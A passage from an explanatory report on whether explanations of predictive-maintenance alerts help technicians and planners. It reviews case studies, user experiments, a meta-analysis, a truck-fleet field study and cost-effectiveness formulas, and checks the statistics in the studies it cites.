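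The guidebook also warns that operators often don't distinguish between a model and its explanation. If an alert is right but its explanation names the wrong part, a technician may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The rejection form should offer "fault found elsewhere" as well as "no fault", because the first points to a bad explanation and the second to a false alarm.

### The Porto metro's explained alarm

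García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams*, built a second alarm for the air units on the Porto trains. The alarm uses an adaptive random forest of 50 trees that updates itself after every row of data. It sorts each row into one of four classes: normal running, an oil leak in the compressor, an air leak in the air dryer, or an air leak in the systems the unit supplies.

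The inputs come from the unit's 16 signals, recorded from January to June 2022. The program calculates each signal's average, standard deviation, quartiles and Fourier transform (a breakdown of the signal into its frequencies) over four time windows of between 2 and 23 minutes. That gives 400 inputs, of which the researchers kept 336 after dropping those that barely varied.

To explain a prediction, the program follows the row down each tree and notes every input whose value was above the split threshold. It then puts the five most frequent inputs into a text template. For one dryer leak, the list begins with "FFT of Reservoirs from Q1-size sliding window". "FFT" is the fast Fourier transform, "Reservoirs" is the pressure in the air tanks, and the window is 116 seconds long. So the top-ranked evidence is how the tank pressure fluctuated over about two minutes, but the text doesn't describe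 the fluctuation.

García-Méndez and colleagues wrote this list mainly for machine-learning experts, and they give maintenance staff a dashboard with sensor values and plots. The method has a flaw that affects both groups. It counts only values above a threshold, so it ignores every test that a row met with a low value. A leak lowers pressure, so the list may omit the most direct evidence of one.

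The system's accuracy was 99.62%, and its F1 averaged 98.90% over the four classes. With only averages and standard deviations as inputs, accuracy was 97.53% and average F1 was 88.07%. The additional inputs, which make the text hard to read, therefore improved both scores.

Neither score shows that the system would catch the next leak. The data contain only three failures, each of a different kind. In the test, the model received the correct label for each row before classifying the next one. The researchers had also labelled the two hours before each failure as part of that failure, and in service nobody could supply those labels until after the breakdown.

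If the rows were in time order, a program that repeated the last label it received would do better on this test than the forest. The researchers kept one row in 50, or about 12,100 rows, and the label changes only at the start and end of each failure. The program would therefore make six errors and score 99.95%, while the forest made about 46 errors.

### Rewriting the Porto explanation

The end of the same text holds better evidence. The dryer's discharge pressure had been abnormal for more than 30 minutes, the pressure at the pneumatic panel for more than 15 and the tank pressure for more than 10. With those lines and the dataset's description of its sensors, an engineer could write this alert (the train number and the 7.8 bar reading are invented):

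| Part | Text of the alert |
|---|---|
| Suspected component | Air dryer on train 7, probable air leak |
| Evidence | Pressure abnormal at the dryer for over 30 minutes, at the pneumatic panel for over 15 and in the tanks for over 10. Tanks now at 7.8 bar. The low-pressure signal comes on below 7 bar. |
| Urgency | Check at the next terminus. The unit has no backup, and the train must leave service if it fails. |
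| Confidence | Low. The records contain only one earlier dryer leak. |
| Inspect first | Joints and drain valve of the dryer, with soapy water, while the compressor is running |
| Your finding | Leak in dryer / leak elsewhere / sensor fault / no fault |

The explanation no longer shows the Fourier inputs, though a data scientist should still be able to open them from the same screen. The inspection step is only a plausible example, and the operator's own engineers would have to supply the actual step for each kind of fault. That would take an afternoon for three kinds of fault, but much longer for a plant with hundreds of machine types.

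Showing "99.62%" would be worse than showing the confidence line, even though the line may make the system look unimpressive. A technician who read that figure could replace a working dryer without testing it.

### What planners preferred in five mines

*Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype* (Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin, 2024) describes a prototype of the software mines use to keep work orders and plan repairs. The researchers tested VulcanH by video call with nine maintenance experts from five Canadian mines. Five were supervisors, and the others were a planner, a maintenance specialist and two data managers. The group is therefore more representative of people who schedule repairs than of those who carry them out.

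Each participant planned a week's maintenance for a fictitious fleet of 17 vehicles. They chose three loaders, ranked four or five work orders for each, and placed the loaders in a calendar. They did this twice, once with ordinary preventive maintenance and once with predictions of remaining life. The researchers had written the predictions in advance, without using a model, and made them reliable.

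Participants then ranked four ways of presenting a prediction:

1. The remaining life in engine-hours.
2. The same, with a confidence score.
3. The same, with a sentence in plain English and a suggested action.
4. The same, with a curve of the probable remaining life and a timeline for the repair.

The researchers expected the third option to be the most popular, but six of the nine participants ranked the fourth first. Several of them wanted as much information as possible, and some preferred the curve even though they didn't fully understand it at first. Two found the curve too hard to read and therefore useless. Participants who were not supervisors tended to prefer the plain sentence, and the bare number ranked last.

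These are stated preferences, and the participants had used only the second of the four versions during the planning task. Nobody measured the quality of the schedules, so it is unknown whether the curve led to better ones.

Seven of the nine participants followed the system's suggestions without questioning them, which is more worrying than their rankings. Their average score on a ten-item questionnaire about willingness to rely on the system was 4.83 out of 7. Robatto Simard and colleagues think the high confidence scores, the difficulty of the task and the lack of context may explain this reliance. Because every suggestion was sound, the test couldn't show whether an expert would have noticed a bad one.

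Some participants also wanted information on staff, costs and parts, which the prototype left out. Under the researchers' requirements, drawn from an earlier study of mines, a work order should show the trades needed, the hours for each trade, the criticality and the expected date. A planner who receives the Porto alert above would still have to find out how long a dryer repair takes and whether a fitter is on shift. The planner's copy should include both and can leave out the instruction about soapy water.

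### What pulp-mill operators asked for

Zhang, Methnani and colleagues began *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* by studying how operators already work. In 2022 and 2023 they interviewed and observed ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants, for about an hour each. The operators try to keep the pulp's Kappa value close to 30. This value measures how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres, is left in the pulp.

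When the value drifts, they first plot up to the last eight hours of related variables and look for an obvious cause. If they don't find one, they search weeks, months or even a year back for a similar situation and see what worked then.

The researchers built a screen around this habit. A neural network forecasts the Kappa value, and the program finds five similar past periods in which the value stayed between 27 and 32. Beside them, a bar chart shows how much weight the network gave each sensor. A third panel plots current and past readings together.

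Zhang and colleagues call the past periods counterfactuals, although they concede that the method doesn't look for the smallest change that would fix the forecast. Because each example really happened, it is physically possible, unlike many of the computed counterfactuals for engines.

In February 2024, five operators at one plant tried the prototype. Four said that the past periods and the bar chart together helped them most to understand a forecast. For deciding what to adjust, three chose the past periods alone and one chose both. However, the researchers noticed that some participants mainly used the comparison with past periods, regardless of their survey answers. The operators also wanted to know when each past period occurred, whether the data came from sensors or the laboratory, and what else was going on in the plant.

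This evidence is weak and again concerns preferences. The prototype mislabeled some sensors, which the researchers discovered too late to correct, so they asked the operators to treat it as a mock-up. The screen also forecast pulp quality rather than machine failures, which are much rarer and leave fewer past cases to compare.

Maintenance technicians would probably also ask for past cases, because they too reason from the last time they saw a fault. An alert could include the most similar earlier case, with its date, its readings and what the technician found on opening the machine. This requires properly completed repair records, rather than work orders that read only "fixed".

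### Why false alarms wear out attention

Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*, from October 2026, reports that aircraft maintenance companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Reliamag's *Avoiding Predictive Maintenance False Alarms*, a trade-site article, argues that false alarms waste investigators' time and push plants back towards reactive repairs. Both fit common experience, but measurements of how often maintenance staff follow up alerts after a run of false ones are hard to find, so the case against false alarms rests mostly on reasoning.

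The Scania truck model has a precision of 3.9%, so a mechanic who checks 20 alerts has a 45% chance of finding no failure. For a mechanic who has never seen a correct alert, it is sensible to spend the next hour on a truck that is known to be broken rather than on another alert.

Lost attention then cancels the model's main strength. If technicians check only half of the alerts and can't tell the real ones from the false ones, the share of failures they catch is

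$$\text{recall} \times \text{share of alerts checked} = 0.90 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

An explanation can improve on this if it helps them pick the right half, which only a controlled experiment can establish.

This also changes where to set the alert threshold. The rule that sets it from the costs of false alarms and missed failures assumes that somebody acts on every alert. If each false alarm makes technicians a little less likely to check the next alert, it costs more than the hour it wastes, and the threshold should be higher. Estimating how much higher requires a record of which alerts technicians checked, so a plant should log this from the first day.

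Some false alarms can be prevented by changing how the system presents its results. A system that classifies one row of a train's readings every second, with an error rate of 0.38% as in the Porto test, would misclassify about 330 rows a day. If each row could trigger a message, the workshop would soon switch the messages off. The system should wait until a fault class has persisted for several minutes, then issue one alert and update it as the readings change. It can also put weak alerts on a list for the machine's next scheduled service and send phone messages only for failures that would stop a train.

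The VulcanH participants show the opposite danger. They had seen only good suggestions and mostly stopped checking them. People's experience with a system probably affects how they treat its next alert at least as much as the alert's wording does.

### Letting a language model write the text

Fixed templates are clumsy when there are many kinds of fault. A language model can turn the same facts into natural sentences, but it can also invent a number or name the wrong cause. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) limits this risk by keeping the model out of the diagnosis.

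Conventional statistical detectors watch a single sensor. When its reading departs from normal, they decide whether the process has changed, the instrument is faulty, the data were corrupted on the way, or the cause is undetermined. A language model running on a local computer receives that decision, the evidence for it and a list of eight permitted next checks. It writes a short explanation and picks a check. A program then tests the reply against six rules:

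- The reply has the required format.
- It names the cause that the detectors decided on.
- Every number in it appears in the evidence, allowing for rounding.
- The recommended check belongs to that cause.
- No sentence asserts a different cause, judged by a list of phrases.
- The explanation has at most 80 words.

If a reply breaks any rule or the model's server fails, the operator gets a fixed template instead. When the server failed in Klymenko's tests, the template appeared within 10.3 seconds.

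Klymenko tested four models on 260 simulated incidents, running one model through two software frameworks, for a total of 1,300 explanations. Of these, 1,296 passed. The four that failed all lacked a closing bracket, so the rules never caught a wrong cause or an invented number. They serve as a safeguard in case a later model or prompt produces worse explanations.

An explanation can pass the rules and still be false. Klymenko read 50 of the accepted explanations and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. The four failures all came from one model, which, for example, described growing noise as a bias. Two other texts gave the 40 seconds that the detectors took to decide as the time a sensor had been stuck, and passed the rule because the number was in the evidence. Klymenko, who built the system, was the only judge, and no operators took part.

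The detectors themselves were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents gave the wrong cause, so about one text in ten was wrong. A reader cannot tell this from a well-written explanation, which is a good reason to print the readings next to it.

Some of the accepted explanations contained little information. The smallest model included a measurement from the evidence in 14% of its explanations, and the largest did so in 65%. The largest model took about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with a quarter of a second for the smallest. The fallback template, which replaces rejected explanations, always prints two lines of evidence, so it would often have given an operator more information than the smaller models' accepted explanations did.

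Klymenko also asked the models to diagnose the incidents. They identified the true cause in 47% to 59% of incidents when given the same evidence and in 5% to 41% when given the raw readings, while the detectors identified it in 90%. Two of the models attributed almost every set of raw readings to an instrument fault. But all four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small enough to run on one graphics card, and Klymenko designed both the detectors and the simulated incidents. The result is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do, especially if they could also read maintenance logs and neighbouring sensors.

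Keeping the decision separate is still attractive for a plant that already has a tree ensemble, because engineers can measure the ensemble's precision and recall on past failures to judge how far to trust it. The same six rules would work with an ensemble's alert in place of the detectors' decision. For the three fault classes on the Porto trains, though, a template with the right six parts would be enough without a language model.

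## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

The planners and pulp-mill operators told researchers which displays they liked. To learn whether a display improves decisions, researchers have to run an experiment and score what people decide. Few have done this with maintenance tasks.

### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, every participant sees the same model outputs, but only some participants also see explanations. Many studies instead compare people who have an explained model with people who have no model, so any benefit from the predictions counts in favour of the explanations.

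The test also has to include cases where the model is wrong. Otherwise agreeing with it is always a good decision, as it was for the mine planners, even if the person hasn't thought about it. A thorough test includes correct outputs with wrong explanations as well, because an alert can correctly flag a machine but identify the wrong part.

Researchers should count separately how often people follow the model when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Following a wrong output is over-reliance, and an overall score can hide it. Suppose an explanation makes people agree with a model more readily, so that they follow 90% of its correct outputs instead of 80%, and 70% of its wrong outputs instead of 50%. The effect on 100 decisions depends on how good the model is (invented figures):

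| Correct outputs per 100 | Good decisions without explanations | Good decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 74 | 78 |
| 50 | 65 | 60 |
| 20 | 56 | 42 |

At these rates, the explanation helps only if more than two thirds of the model's outputs are correct. A researcher who tested the explanation with an accurate model would recommend it, and a workshop where most alerts are false would then make worse decisions by following that recommendation.

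Trust needs its own measurement, usually a questionnaire, because people can report more trust while deciding worse.

Scoring decisions also requires a right answer. Müller and Knoll, in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, point out that many real decisions depend on subjective criteria, such as whether an imperfect food item still looks edible. A mechanic who decides that a worn belt can last until the next service makes a similar judgement. A test has to score such decisions against what happened later or what technicians found when they opened the machine.

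### The Toronto experiment on hydraulic components

*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021), from the University of Toronto, is one of the few controlled tests with a maintenance task. Its participants were 24 chemical-engineering students, ten of whom had worked in the process industry. Each student judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. A decision aid gave its own estimate every time.

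The aid was based on a random forest with thousands of trees and 68 inputs. Because that was too complicated for the experiment, the researchers kept only five sensor averages as inputs for each component. They took the thresholds from the forest's trees but calculated the input weights from engineering principles. The students therefore saw a simulation of an explained forest, not SHAP values from a real one.

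Each student completed 48 trials in four blocks of 12, which took about four and a half hours over two days. Every block showed the aid's estimate, a diagram of the system, graphs of the sensor averages and a table of the probability of each state. One block showed only these, one added a chart of the five weights, one added the if–then rules behind the estimate, and one added both. The researchers varied the order of the blocks between students.

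The aid was wrong in 8 of the 48 trials, so it was 83.3% reliable. In four of these, it used an input that was not among the five the imaginary company had approved. In the other four, it gave too much weight to a value computed from several sensors. That value was within 0.5% of its threshold, and company practice was to give it the least weight in that range. In principle, a student who looked at the weights could have spotted both kinds of error.

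The researchers compared each explanation with the block without one. They report odds ratios, where the odds are correct answers divided by incorrect ones. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 1.52 would raise 75% accuracy to 82%. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.

| Explanation shown | Correct state | Aid right, student followed it | Aid wrong, student rejected it |
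|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.52 (*p* = 0.06) | 1.61 (*p* = 0.07) | 1.43 (*p* = 0.42) |
| Rules | 0.96 (*p* = 0.88) | 0.88 (*p* = 0.60) | 1.30 (*p* = 0.55) |
| Both | 1.23 (*p* = 0.33) | 1.19 (*p* = 0.48) | 1.43 (*p* = 0.42) |

The paper prints 0.17 instead of 1.19, probably by mistake, since 0.17 is the logarithm of the ratio. None of the differences is statistically significant. Explanations also had no significant effect on trust, workload or response time. For the students' confidence in their answers, the paper gives a *p*-value of 0.66, but the test statistic printed beside it (2.56) corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.06, so one of the two numbers is wrong.

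Rajabiyazdi and colleagues conclude that showing operators the reasons for an estimate does not necessarily affect their performance. The researchers' caution is justified because the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect.

### What 24 students could and could not show

The strongest evidence for explanations in these results is the odds ratio of 1.52 for the chart of weights. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.99 to 2.34, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the odds. It is also the most favourable of three comparisons, and the overall test across the four displays gave a *p*-value of 0.15. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment. One with about 50 students would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

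The results on over-reliance are much less informative. With two wrong outputs per block, the 24 students saw only 48 wrong outputs under each display. The ratio for rejecting them with the weights on screen was 1.43, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 3.36. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if an explanation raised the share of wrong outputs that students rejected from, say, 50% to 77%. Detecting a ratio of 1.43 would take about 300 students, or many more wrong outputs per student. But people who often see the aid fail will stop relying on it.

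The task may also have limited how much explanations could help. The researchers trained the students to read the five values, compare them with the thresholds and average the probabilities for each state. Anyone who followed this procedure reached the right answer without looking at the aid's reasons. A technician working on a real pump has no such procedure, so explanations could help more there than in this experiment.

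The same laboratory's *Human-AI Interaction* page lists a 2023 experiment on two other kinds of explanation, normative and contrastive, for reliability maintenance.

A driving-simulator experiment completed in 2026 as a doctoral project is closer to real fault-finding. Participants drove a simulated vehicle until it developed a fault, then tried to identify the fault with help from a random forest. They got no explanation, a chart, a text explanation, or both. The researcher measured accuracy, speed, confidence and satisfaction separately, as a good test should. But the university currently restricts the full text to its campus, and the public abstract gives no results.

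### Heatmaps in a Siemens factory

The strongest evidence that explanations can help factory staff comes from quality inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to check photographs of circuit boards. Each worker had 35 minutes for 200 boards, of which 28 were defective. An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could make mistakes. About half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas that looked different from a faultless board.

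The final sample was 48 workers, who averaged 13.8 years' experience and made 9,600 assessments. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. It was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without, a difference of 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the others. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

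The researchers ran the same kind of experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the share of lesions they found stayed at 90.4%.

In both experiments, the published figures imply that the AI system alone made five errors, two missed cases and three false alarms. The average errors per person then work out as follows:

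| Error | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: overruled a correct output (of 195) | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Factory: accepted a wrong output (of 5) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Radiology: overruled a correct output (of 45) | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Radiology: accepted a wrong output (of 5) | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from people no longer overruling the system when it was right. The factory workers also caught more of its mistakes with heatmaps, but this finding is based on five boards. The radiologists with heatmaps accepted slightly more wrong outputs, which suggests a little over-reliance, though the difference could be due to chance.

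Workers who saw only the score did worse than the system alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Those given heatmaps did slightly better than the system. Both groups used the system, so the experiment doesn't show how much the system itself helped.

Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one kind of task and one kind of explanation. Defects were also more common in the experiment (14% of the boards) than in the workers' normal job. When they repeated the inspection task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, so people with little expertise can benefit from heatmaps too.

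### When the highlight is in the wrong place

The Siemens heatmaps usually pointed to the defect. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld tested what happens when highlights point elsewhere, in two experiments that simulated quality control in a chocolate factory. Participants looked at moulds of chocolate bars and decided whether any bar was faulty. They always knew whether the AI system had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of the experiment they also saw the areas behind its decision highlighted.

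According to *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024), highlights generally made participants faster. Participants made fewer errors when the system highlighted the fault, but more when it highlighted an intact area and the fault was somewhere else. Eye tracking showed that they made these extra errors because they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and so looked at the actual fault less often. The effects varied widely from person to person.

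Explanations in maintenance can cause errors similar to those caused by misplaced highlights. A technician whom the explanation sent to the air-handling unit's fan might never check the failed pressure sensor, much as the participants stopped searching the mould. An alert could reduce this risk by naming a second possible cause, or by asking the technician to check the sensor before touching the machine.

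### From images to sensor alerts

A heatmap is easier to check than a SHAP chart because it marks a place in the photograph that the worker has to judge. The worker can look there and see within seconds whether a component is missing, without relying on the AI system. A SHAP chart that attributes an alert to "vibration, 1.2" gives a number from the same sensor that the model used, so the technician can't check it from the chart alone.

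The Siemens result therefore probably applies to alerts that send a technician to something visible or measurable, as the rewritten Porto alert does. A thermal image of a hot bearing would be an even closer match. The result probably doesn't apply to a ranking of Fourier inputs.

The models also differ in quality. The Siemens system classified 97.5% of the boards correctly, so workers gained a lot by overruling it less. On the Scania trucks, nearly all alerts were false, so explanations would have to help mechanics pick out the real ones. The Siemens experiment gives little evidence on whether explanations can do this, because its system made so few mistakes.

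The base rate also differs. One board in seven was defective, so the factory workers regularly found real defects, while a mechanic who checks truck alerts rarely finds one.

### What people like and what helps them

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of explanation for loan decisions. They asked 179 people, mostly students and online participants, to accept or reject applications with advice from a random forest. Each person saw four cases, two of which the forest got wrong, and decided on each before and after seeing an explanation. Depending on the group, the explanation was a list of important inputs, an if–then rule or a counterfactual.

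The researchers also told half of the participants that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate, although everyone had the same model. Before seeing any explanation, those told 96% made 0.26 fewer correct decisions out of four. Chae and colleagues suggest that this group trusted the model's advice too readily. This supports not showing technicians a model's overall accuracy.

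| Explanation | Change in correct decisions (effect size) | Satisfaction, 96% group | Satisfaction, 63% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important inputs | Not significant (0.22) | 3.66 | 3.39 |
| Rule | Not significant (0.05) | 3.80 | 3.61 |
| Counterfactual | +0.31 out of four (0.43) | 3.41 | 3.19 |

The effect size is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people. Satisfaction is rated from 1 to 5. People liked the counterfactuals least, although those were the only explanations followed by a significant improvement, and preferred the rules, which didn't help them, over all the others. A plant that chose a display based on its technicians' preferences could therefore pick one that doesn't improve their decisions.

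The improvement itself is doubtful. No participant reconsidered a case without seeing an explanation, so some of the gain may come simply from thinking again. The figures for the group that counterfactuals helped most, which had seen the 63% label, also contain an error. After the explanation, its members agreed with the model in 3.48 cases on average and decided 2.84 cases correctly. Agreeing with a correct output adds one to both counts, while any decision about a wrong output adds one to only one of them. Each participant saw two correct and two wrong outputs, so the counts can add up to at most 6. These averages add up to 6.32, so at least one of them must be wrong.

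The researchers could not confirm that a chart of weights improved the Toronto students' decisions, and the same was true of the loan participants. The students' trust did not change either. These results give a plant no reason to measure satisfaction or trust instead of scoring decisions.

### The average of many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies concerned choices between categories, such as "faulty" or "not faulty". Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

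People who had a model with explanations did better than people who had no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), so the average person with an explained model scored higher than about 70% of the unsupported group. They did better than people who had the same kind of model without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), so the average person with explanations scored higher than about 54% of that group. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction and not from its explanation.

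Even the figure of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and reported all their results:

| Risk of bias | Number of studies | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

The effect in the low-risk studies was not statistically significant. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

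The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Explanations based on important inputs had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Haag's result for counterfactuals is a further reason to doubt the loan experiment, and the results do not support the pulp-mill operators' preference for past cases.

An average near zero can include both benefits and harm. Results varied moderately between studies, mostly because of a few unusual ones. The factory gain at Siemens was about one standard deviation, or eleven times Haag's average. Haag suggests that results depend on how well an explanation's form fits the task. That would explain why a heatmap can help a person find a missing component, but the meta-analysis didn't test this directly.

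The meta-analysis excluded experiments in which the same people saw several displays, such as the Toronto experiment, and covered no estimates of remaining useful life. It therefore doesn't show whether planners would schedule repairs better if those estimates came with explanations.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* reaches a similar conclusion about images. This 2025 review covers 68 user studies of saliency maps, which are heatmaps showing the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network. Some studies found that the maps helped people, but more found no effect, and some found that the maps made people perform worse. The accuracy of the AI system strongly affected the results, while the method used to produce the map mattered little. A plant's choice between SHAP and a rival method may therefore matter less to its technicians than the precision of its alerts, although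 this evidence comes from images.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* also reports that people tended to take a saliency map as a sign that the system was right, and so agreed with wrong or uncertain predictions. Even with the maps, people did not always notice when the system had relied on the wrong features. The maps helped less often when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI system. This suggests that in maintenance, explanations are more likely to help data scientists debug a model than to help technicians judge a machine.

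### When an explanation can help

These results fit the idea that an explanation improves a decision if the person can check the reason without relying on the model, and if the model's mistakes look different from its correct outputs.

Checking the model's output has to take less effort than solving the problem from scratch. At Siemens, looking at the highlighted spot was much quicker than searching the whole board. In Toronto, the students had to do the full calculation to verify the aid's estimate, by which point they no longer needed the aid. A useful reason for a pump alert is one that a technician can confirm in a few minutes.

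A technician who knows the machine can spot a false alert from its explanation if the reason makes no sense. For example, if an alert rests on a bearing temperature of −40 °C in a heated hall, the technician can see that the sensor is broken and reject the alert. But vibration can also rise in a healthy machine after a change of load, and the explanation for an alert based on that rise looks the same as the explanation for a real fault. A display can help the technician tell the two apart only if it adds information, such as the load.

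A maintenance team can test whether explanations help people reject false alerts before it designs a screen to show them. It could take 20 past alerts that led to a confirmed fault and 20 false ones, hide the outcomes, and ask an experienced mechanic to sort them using only the explanations. A mechanic who guessed would get about 20 right and would rarely get 26 or more. If several mechanics can't beat guessing, the explanations probably won't help people reject false alerts.

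A system can also be designed so that people have to think about an explanation before they accept the system's advice. Senoner and colleagues mention earlier research on this approach, called cognitive forcing. In a workshop, the form could ask for the technician's own diagnosis before it shows the model's. This takes time on every alert, so it makes more sense for expensive repairs than for a five-minute check.

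Another approach starts from what the person probably believes. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue that people want to know why the answer is one thing rather than another, while ordinary explanations only justify the system's choice. In their experiment with 628 people, explanations that addressed a person's likely mistake improved that person's skill at the task. For a pump, such an explanation might read "cavitation rather than a worn bearing, because the noise stops when the inlet pressure rises". Improving this skill could matter in maintenance, where technicians still have to diagnose machines that no model monitors. But these explanations require knowing which wrong diagnosis a technician is likely to make, and a tree ensemble trained on sensor data doesn't provide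 that information.

### Alerts in a working truck fleet

In all of these experiments, people made decisions about prepared cases. *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) instead studied real repairs at a large American company that runs its own heavy trucks. In March 2020 the company bought a system that warns technicians when a component is at high risk of failing. Each alert gives a problem, such as a coolant leak or engine overheating, and a severity of medium or high. The system uses only sensor readings and fault codes that the technicians could already see. But a truck produces about 4,000 readings a day and a technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks, so no technician could read them all.

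An alert raised the chance of an engine repair in the same week by 18 percentage points, compared with an average weekly chance of 10.5%. Most alerts were therefore not followed by an engine repair that week. Technicians may still have acted on these alerts, either by inspecting the truck and finding nothing or by booking the repair for later.

The frequency of repairs and breakdowns did not change significantly after the system arrived. Harris and Yellen think higher repair costs in the later period hid its effect, so they built a statistical model of how technicians weigh the risk of a breakdown against the cost of a repair. In that model, the technicians judged risk better with the alerts, and the AUC of their implied risk estimates rose from 0.598 to 0.704. Most of the benefit came from fewer unnecessary repairs, because a truck without an alert was probably safe to leave alone. The estimated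 saving per truck depends on this model and on a comparison of different years, not on a randomised trial.

The study shows that professional technicians respond to alerts, but not whether explanations would improve their responses. Every technician got the same kind of alert, which named the problem and gave no further explanation. No published field trial appears to have randomly varied the explanations on maintenance alerts and measured what technicians did next.

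### Running such a trial in a plant

A plant could run a trial in which its software randomly shows or hides the explanation for each alert. The model, the threshold and the rest of the message would stay the same. The plant would then score whether the technician correctly repaired a faulty machine or left a healthy one alone.

The main obstacle is getting enough alerts. If technicians now make the right call on 50% of alerts, detecting a rise to 65% takes about 170 alerts with explanations and 170 without. A plant with 30 alerts a month would need 11 months. Detecting a rise to 55% would take more than 3,000 alerts in total, or almost nine years. A single plant should therefore expect to detect only a large benefit. Several plants would have to pool their data to detect a modest one, which is more likely given Haag's small average effect.

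Replaying old alerts is faster than testing on live ones. If 20 technicians each judge 40 past alerts with known outcomes, the plant gets 800 decisions in an afternoon, roughly enough to detect a rise in correct decisions from 50% to 60%. The set can include false alerts and explanations that name the wrong part, which nobody would deliberately send to a working crew. But technicians face no consequences for wrong answers in a replay, so they may accept or reject alerts more casually than they would on shift. A plant could use a replay to discard displays that don't help, then try the best remaining one on live alerts.

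In a live trial, someone also has to follow up the alerts that technicians reject. If the plant records only the repairs, rejecting an alert looks like a good decision even when the machine fails two weeks later.

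## Working out what interpretability is worth

If a trial shows that explanations change what technicians do, a plant still has to decide whether the change is worth the cost. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025) offer a way to calculate this in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*. They argue that interpretability must lower maintenance costs enough to make up for any loss of accuracy, and they derive formulas for the savings required.

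### When a model pays for itself

Suppose a failure costs *f* and the maintenance that prevents it costs *m*. Each correct alert (a true positive, TP) saves *f* − *m*. Each false alarm (a false positive, FP) wastes *m*, if the plant carries out the full repair whether or not the machine needs it. The model saves money if

$$TP\,(f - m) > FP \cdot m$$

Collecting the terms in *m* gives

$$\frac{m}{f} < \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

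A model saves money when its precision exceeds the cost of a repair divided by the cost of a failure. The Scania truck model has a precision of 3.9%, so it would save money only if a failure cost more than about 26 times as much as a repair.

This condition leaves out missed failures because the plant would have suffered them without the model too. The baseline is therefore a plant that waits for machines to break. A plant that already replaces parts at fixed intervals prevents some of those failures anyway, so it would gain less from the model's correct alerts.

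### The explanation factor

To compare one model with another, Hughes and colleagues divide each model's saving by that of a perfect predictor, which catches all *P* real failures and raises no false alarms. They represent the explanation by a factor α, the cost of maintenance with an explanation divided by the cost without one. If an explanation helps a technician find the fault sooner and a repair costs 800 instead of 1,000, α is 0.8. The result is the cost-effectiveness ratio (CER):

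$$CER = \frac{TP\,(f - \alpha m) - FP \cdot \alpha m}{P\,(f - m)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by *P* times *f*, and writing *c* for the cost ratio, gives a version that needs only the model's test results and two facts about the plant:

$$CER = \frac{\text{recall} - \alpha c\,(\text{recall} + FR)}{1 - c}$$

*FR* is the number of false alarms per real failure. The factor α appears only in the numerator because the perfect predictor gives no explanations. An imperfect model with very good explanations can therefore score above 1.

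When α equals the model's precision, the CER equals its recall. At that point, the discount on all the repairs exactly covers the cost of the unnecessary ones.

### The results on an engine and on simulated lifetimes

Hughes and colleagues first applied the formulas to another group's published results on faults in a car engine. For one type of fault, a neural network found every case and raised only three false alarms. Linear regression, whose weights an engineer can read, had a precision of 0.647 and would be as cost-efficient as the network if its explanations cut maintenance costs by 35.3%. Nobody measured whether reading the weights would cut costs by that much.

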